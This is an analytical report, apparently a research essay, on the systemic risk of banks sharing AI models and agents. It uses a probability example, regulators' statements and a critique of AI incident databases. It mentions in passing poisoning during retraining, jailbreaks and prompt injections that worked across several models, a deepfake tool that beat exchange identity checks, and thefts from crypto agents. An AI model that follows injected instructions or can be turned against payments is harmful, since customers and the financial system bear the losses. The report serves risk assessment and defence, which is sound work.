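The public cases don't support the retraining pattern. Timber Hill's program updated its prices after each trade, so the traders could influence its next prices, but it didn't learn from their trades. Zeng and colleagues place six of their 17 types of attack in the training and updating stage, but their taxonomy lists possible attacks, and much of the evidence for these six comes from experiments.

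Slow poisoning could also happen without leaving a recognisable case, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that banks are safe. It is still a reason to put cheaper, better-supported fixes first.

No case clearly fits the shared-supplier pattern either. Two Sigma's supposedly independent models allegedly came to share one set of forecasts, which resembles a shared supplier, but this happened within one firm. The theft from 14 Bankr wallets affected several customers of one service, but its cause is still unclear.

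There is better evidence that different models share weaknesses. Of the 66 jailbreak and prompt-injection reports near the start of AVID's 2026 list, 52 (79%) have titles indicating that the attack worked on multiple models. The share among all jailbreaks may be lower, because people may be more likely to submit attacks that work widely. Even so, a bank that switches models after an attack may still be vulnerable to it.

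### Twenty banks and one component

Suppose each of 20 banks has its own payment agent, and each agent has a 5% chance of containing an exploitable flaw. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least ten banks have one at the same time is

P = Σ C(20, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 10 to 20,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k banks from 20. The result is about 0.000000011, or 1 in 90 million. If all 20 banks use one agent with a 5% chance of a flaw, the chance that at least ten are vulnerable is simply 5%, because either all of them are or none is.

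The average number of vulnerable banks is one whether the banks share an agent or use separate ones. Sharing makes it less likely that any bank is vulnerable, since with separate agents the chance of at least one flaw is 64%. An individual bank could reasonably choose the shared agent, especially if the vendor tests it better than the bank could test its own. But sharing increases the risk to the financial system, which can absorb one bank's failure far more easily than 20 at once.

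A bank that uses a shared model can reduce its exposure to the model's flaws by adding its own controls. Suppose each bank adds its own payee list and transaction limits, and these independently have an 80% chance of blocking an attack on the flaw. The chance that at least ten of the 20 banks are exposed falls from 5% to about 0.013%. But if all the banks buy these controls from the agent's vendor, the controls may fail together too.

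These probabilities are invented, and the example counts vulnerable banks, not successful attacks. An attacker still has to reach each bank, and a prompt injection may work only some of the time. But a shared flaw makes the effort more worthwhile, because the attacker can develop one method and try it on every bank.

### What financial authorities have said

In July 2026, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, published *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*. The note is mostly about hackers who use AI to find and exploit bugs in ordinary software. Attacks on banks' own AI are a different problem, but both involve shared suppliers.

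According to the note, banks depend on a limited number of providers of AI models, cloud computing and cybersecurity services, and often run the same or similar technology. One vulnerability could therefore lead to a cluster of successful attacks, and a bank acting alone could do little about it. The ESRB distinguishes between attacks that hit many firms independently and attacks that together impair the financial system. Attacks on the ten vulnerable banks in the example would not necessarily impair the system.

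The comparison with software is limited because some flaws in a shared model may have no patch. For software bugs, the ESRB warns that attackers can now use AI to work out the bug from its patch within hours.

Regulators may also struggle to see which banks share a model. DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. The ESRB says these registers should help but may miss dependencies further down the supply chain, and some firms are exempt. If 20 banks bought chatbots from 20 vendors that all rented the same model, a list of direct suppliers would show the 20 vendors but not the model they share.

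Shared dependence on a provider can cause harm even without an attack. The ESRB points to the July 2024 failure at CrowdStrike, a security company, which by some estimates cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion. That failure involved conventional software, but a bank could also lose access to its AI. According to the note, Anthropic had withdrawn access to its latest models, citing US export controls, and all but one of the leading AI providers used by the financial sector are headquartered outside the EU.

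The Financial Stability Board, whose members include finance ministries and central banks, had already examined this issue in an October 2025 report on monitoring AI adoption. The report used generative AI as a case study of dependence on outside suppliers and found that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring it. This work is more relevant to attacks on AI than the ESRB's hacking scenarios are, because a bank can't assess a common weakness in its models without knowing who else uses them. Neither body has shown how likely a simultaneous failure is, and the ESRB says its three scenarios are illustrations to which it assigns no likelihood.

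### What the counts cannot show

The databases don't record how many systems are in use, so readers can't calculate failure rates from them. Suppose 1,000 firms use face checks and 50 use payment agents, and each group has two thefts in a year. A table of incidents would make the two technologies look equally risky, but the rate would be 0.2% for face checks and 4% for agents. The real rates could differ in the same direction, since remote identity checks are common and very few firms give agents broad autonomy.

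Public visibility also affects which cases people find. Anyone can see a cryptocurrency wallet lose money, but a bank can record a similar theft privately as fraud. The prominence of crypto agents among the known losses may therefore be due more to public ledgers than to the agents themselves. News outlets are more likely to cover an unusual attack, such as a theft by Morse code, than a borrower who manipulates a credit model.

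One finding can also appear several times, and the evidence can look stronger each time. Researchers on the security team Cato CTRL found criminals selling ProKYC, a deepfake tool. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 819* says that the tool "allegedly" facilitated fraud and describes a demonstration video in which it beat the checks at the crypto exchange ByBit. PromptRiskDB's *ProKYC*, a copy of the ATLAS record, labels the case an incident. The OECD's *Deepfake Tool ProKYC Exploited for Crypto Exchange Fraud* (2024) groups several news articles, and the explanation beside one of them mentions fraudulent accounts and losses for investors.

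Someone adding up entries across the databases could count one seller's demonstration as three incidents. The demonstration is weak evidence that any particular exchange lost money, and recording it in three databases doesn't make that evidence stronger.

The Shanghai case has the opposite problem, because the loss was real but is easy to attribute to the wrong cause. MITRE (2023) said in a fact sheet that an attack on a facial recognition system had caused losses of over $77 million, but that figure was the income from the whole invoice fraud.

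The year in an entry's number may not match its report date. The first 58 AVID reports numbered for 2026 all have report dates between September 2024 and April 2025. A chart based on those numbers would show a burst of vulnerabilities in 2026 that mostly reflects when AVID added them.

Laboratory attacks also outnumber recorded losses. FinVault alone contains 856 attacks on simulated financial agents, more than 12 times the 68 case studies that EC-Council counts in all of ATLAS. A researcher can generate hundreds of attacks in an afternoon, but a loss enters a database only if someone notices it, makes it public and submits it. A combined total would therefore mostly measure the amount of research.

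MITRE has made them somewhat easier to separate with a filter that selects ATLAS techniques by maturity level (Cunningham, 2026). But the levels apply to techniques in general, so a technique that worked against an email service may never have worked against a bank.

### The figure of 500 attacks

In their March 2026 paper, Krawczyk and colleagues cite an analysis that recorded 500 adversarial attacks, of which 53.6% targeted weaknesses in models, 35.2% targeted data and 11.2% targeted deployment. They present these figures as evidence of the scale of attacks on AI and say the figures cover only a subset of reported incidents.

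The figures come from a 2025 paper by Olutimehin and colleagues on SSRN, a website for research papers that may not have been peer reviewed. Krawczyk and colleagues give the underlying source as the "MITRE ATLAS AI Model Vulnerabilities Dataset". That dataset can't be a list of ATLAS case studies, because ATLAS had only 42 of them in November 2025, after the paper appeared.

No public dataset with that name seems to exist, so it's unclear whether the 500 rows describe real attacks, experiments or simulated data. A complete record of events would be unlikely to total exactly 500, though the rows could be a sample from a larger set. Unless the dataset is found and documents real events, the 53.6% figure isn't reliable evidence of where attackers strike or a sound basis for dividing a bank's security budget.
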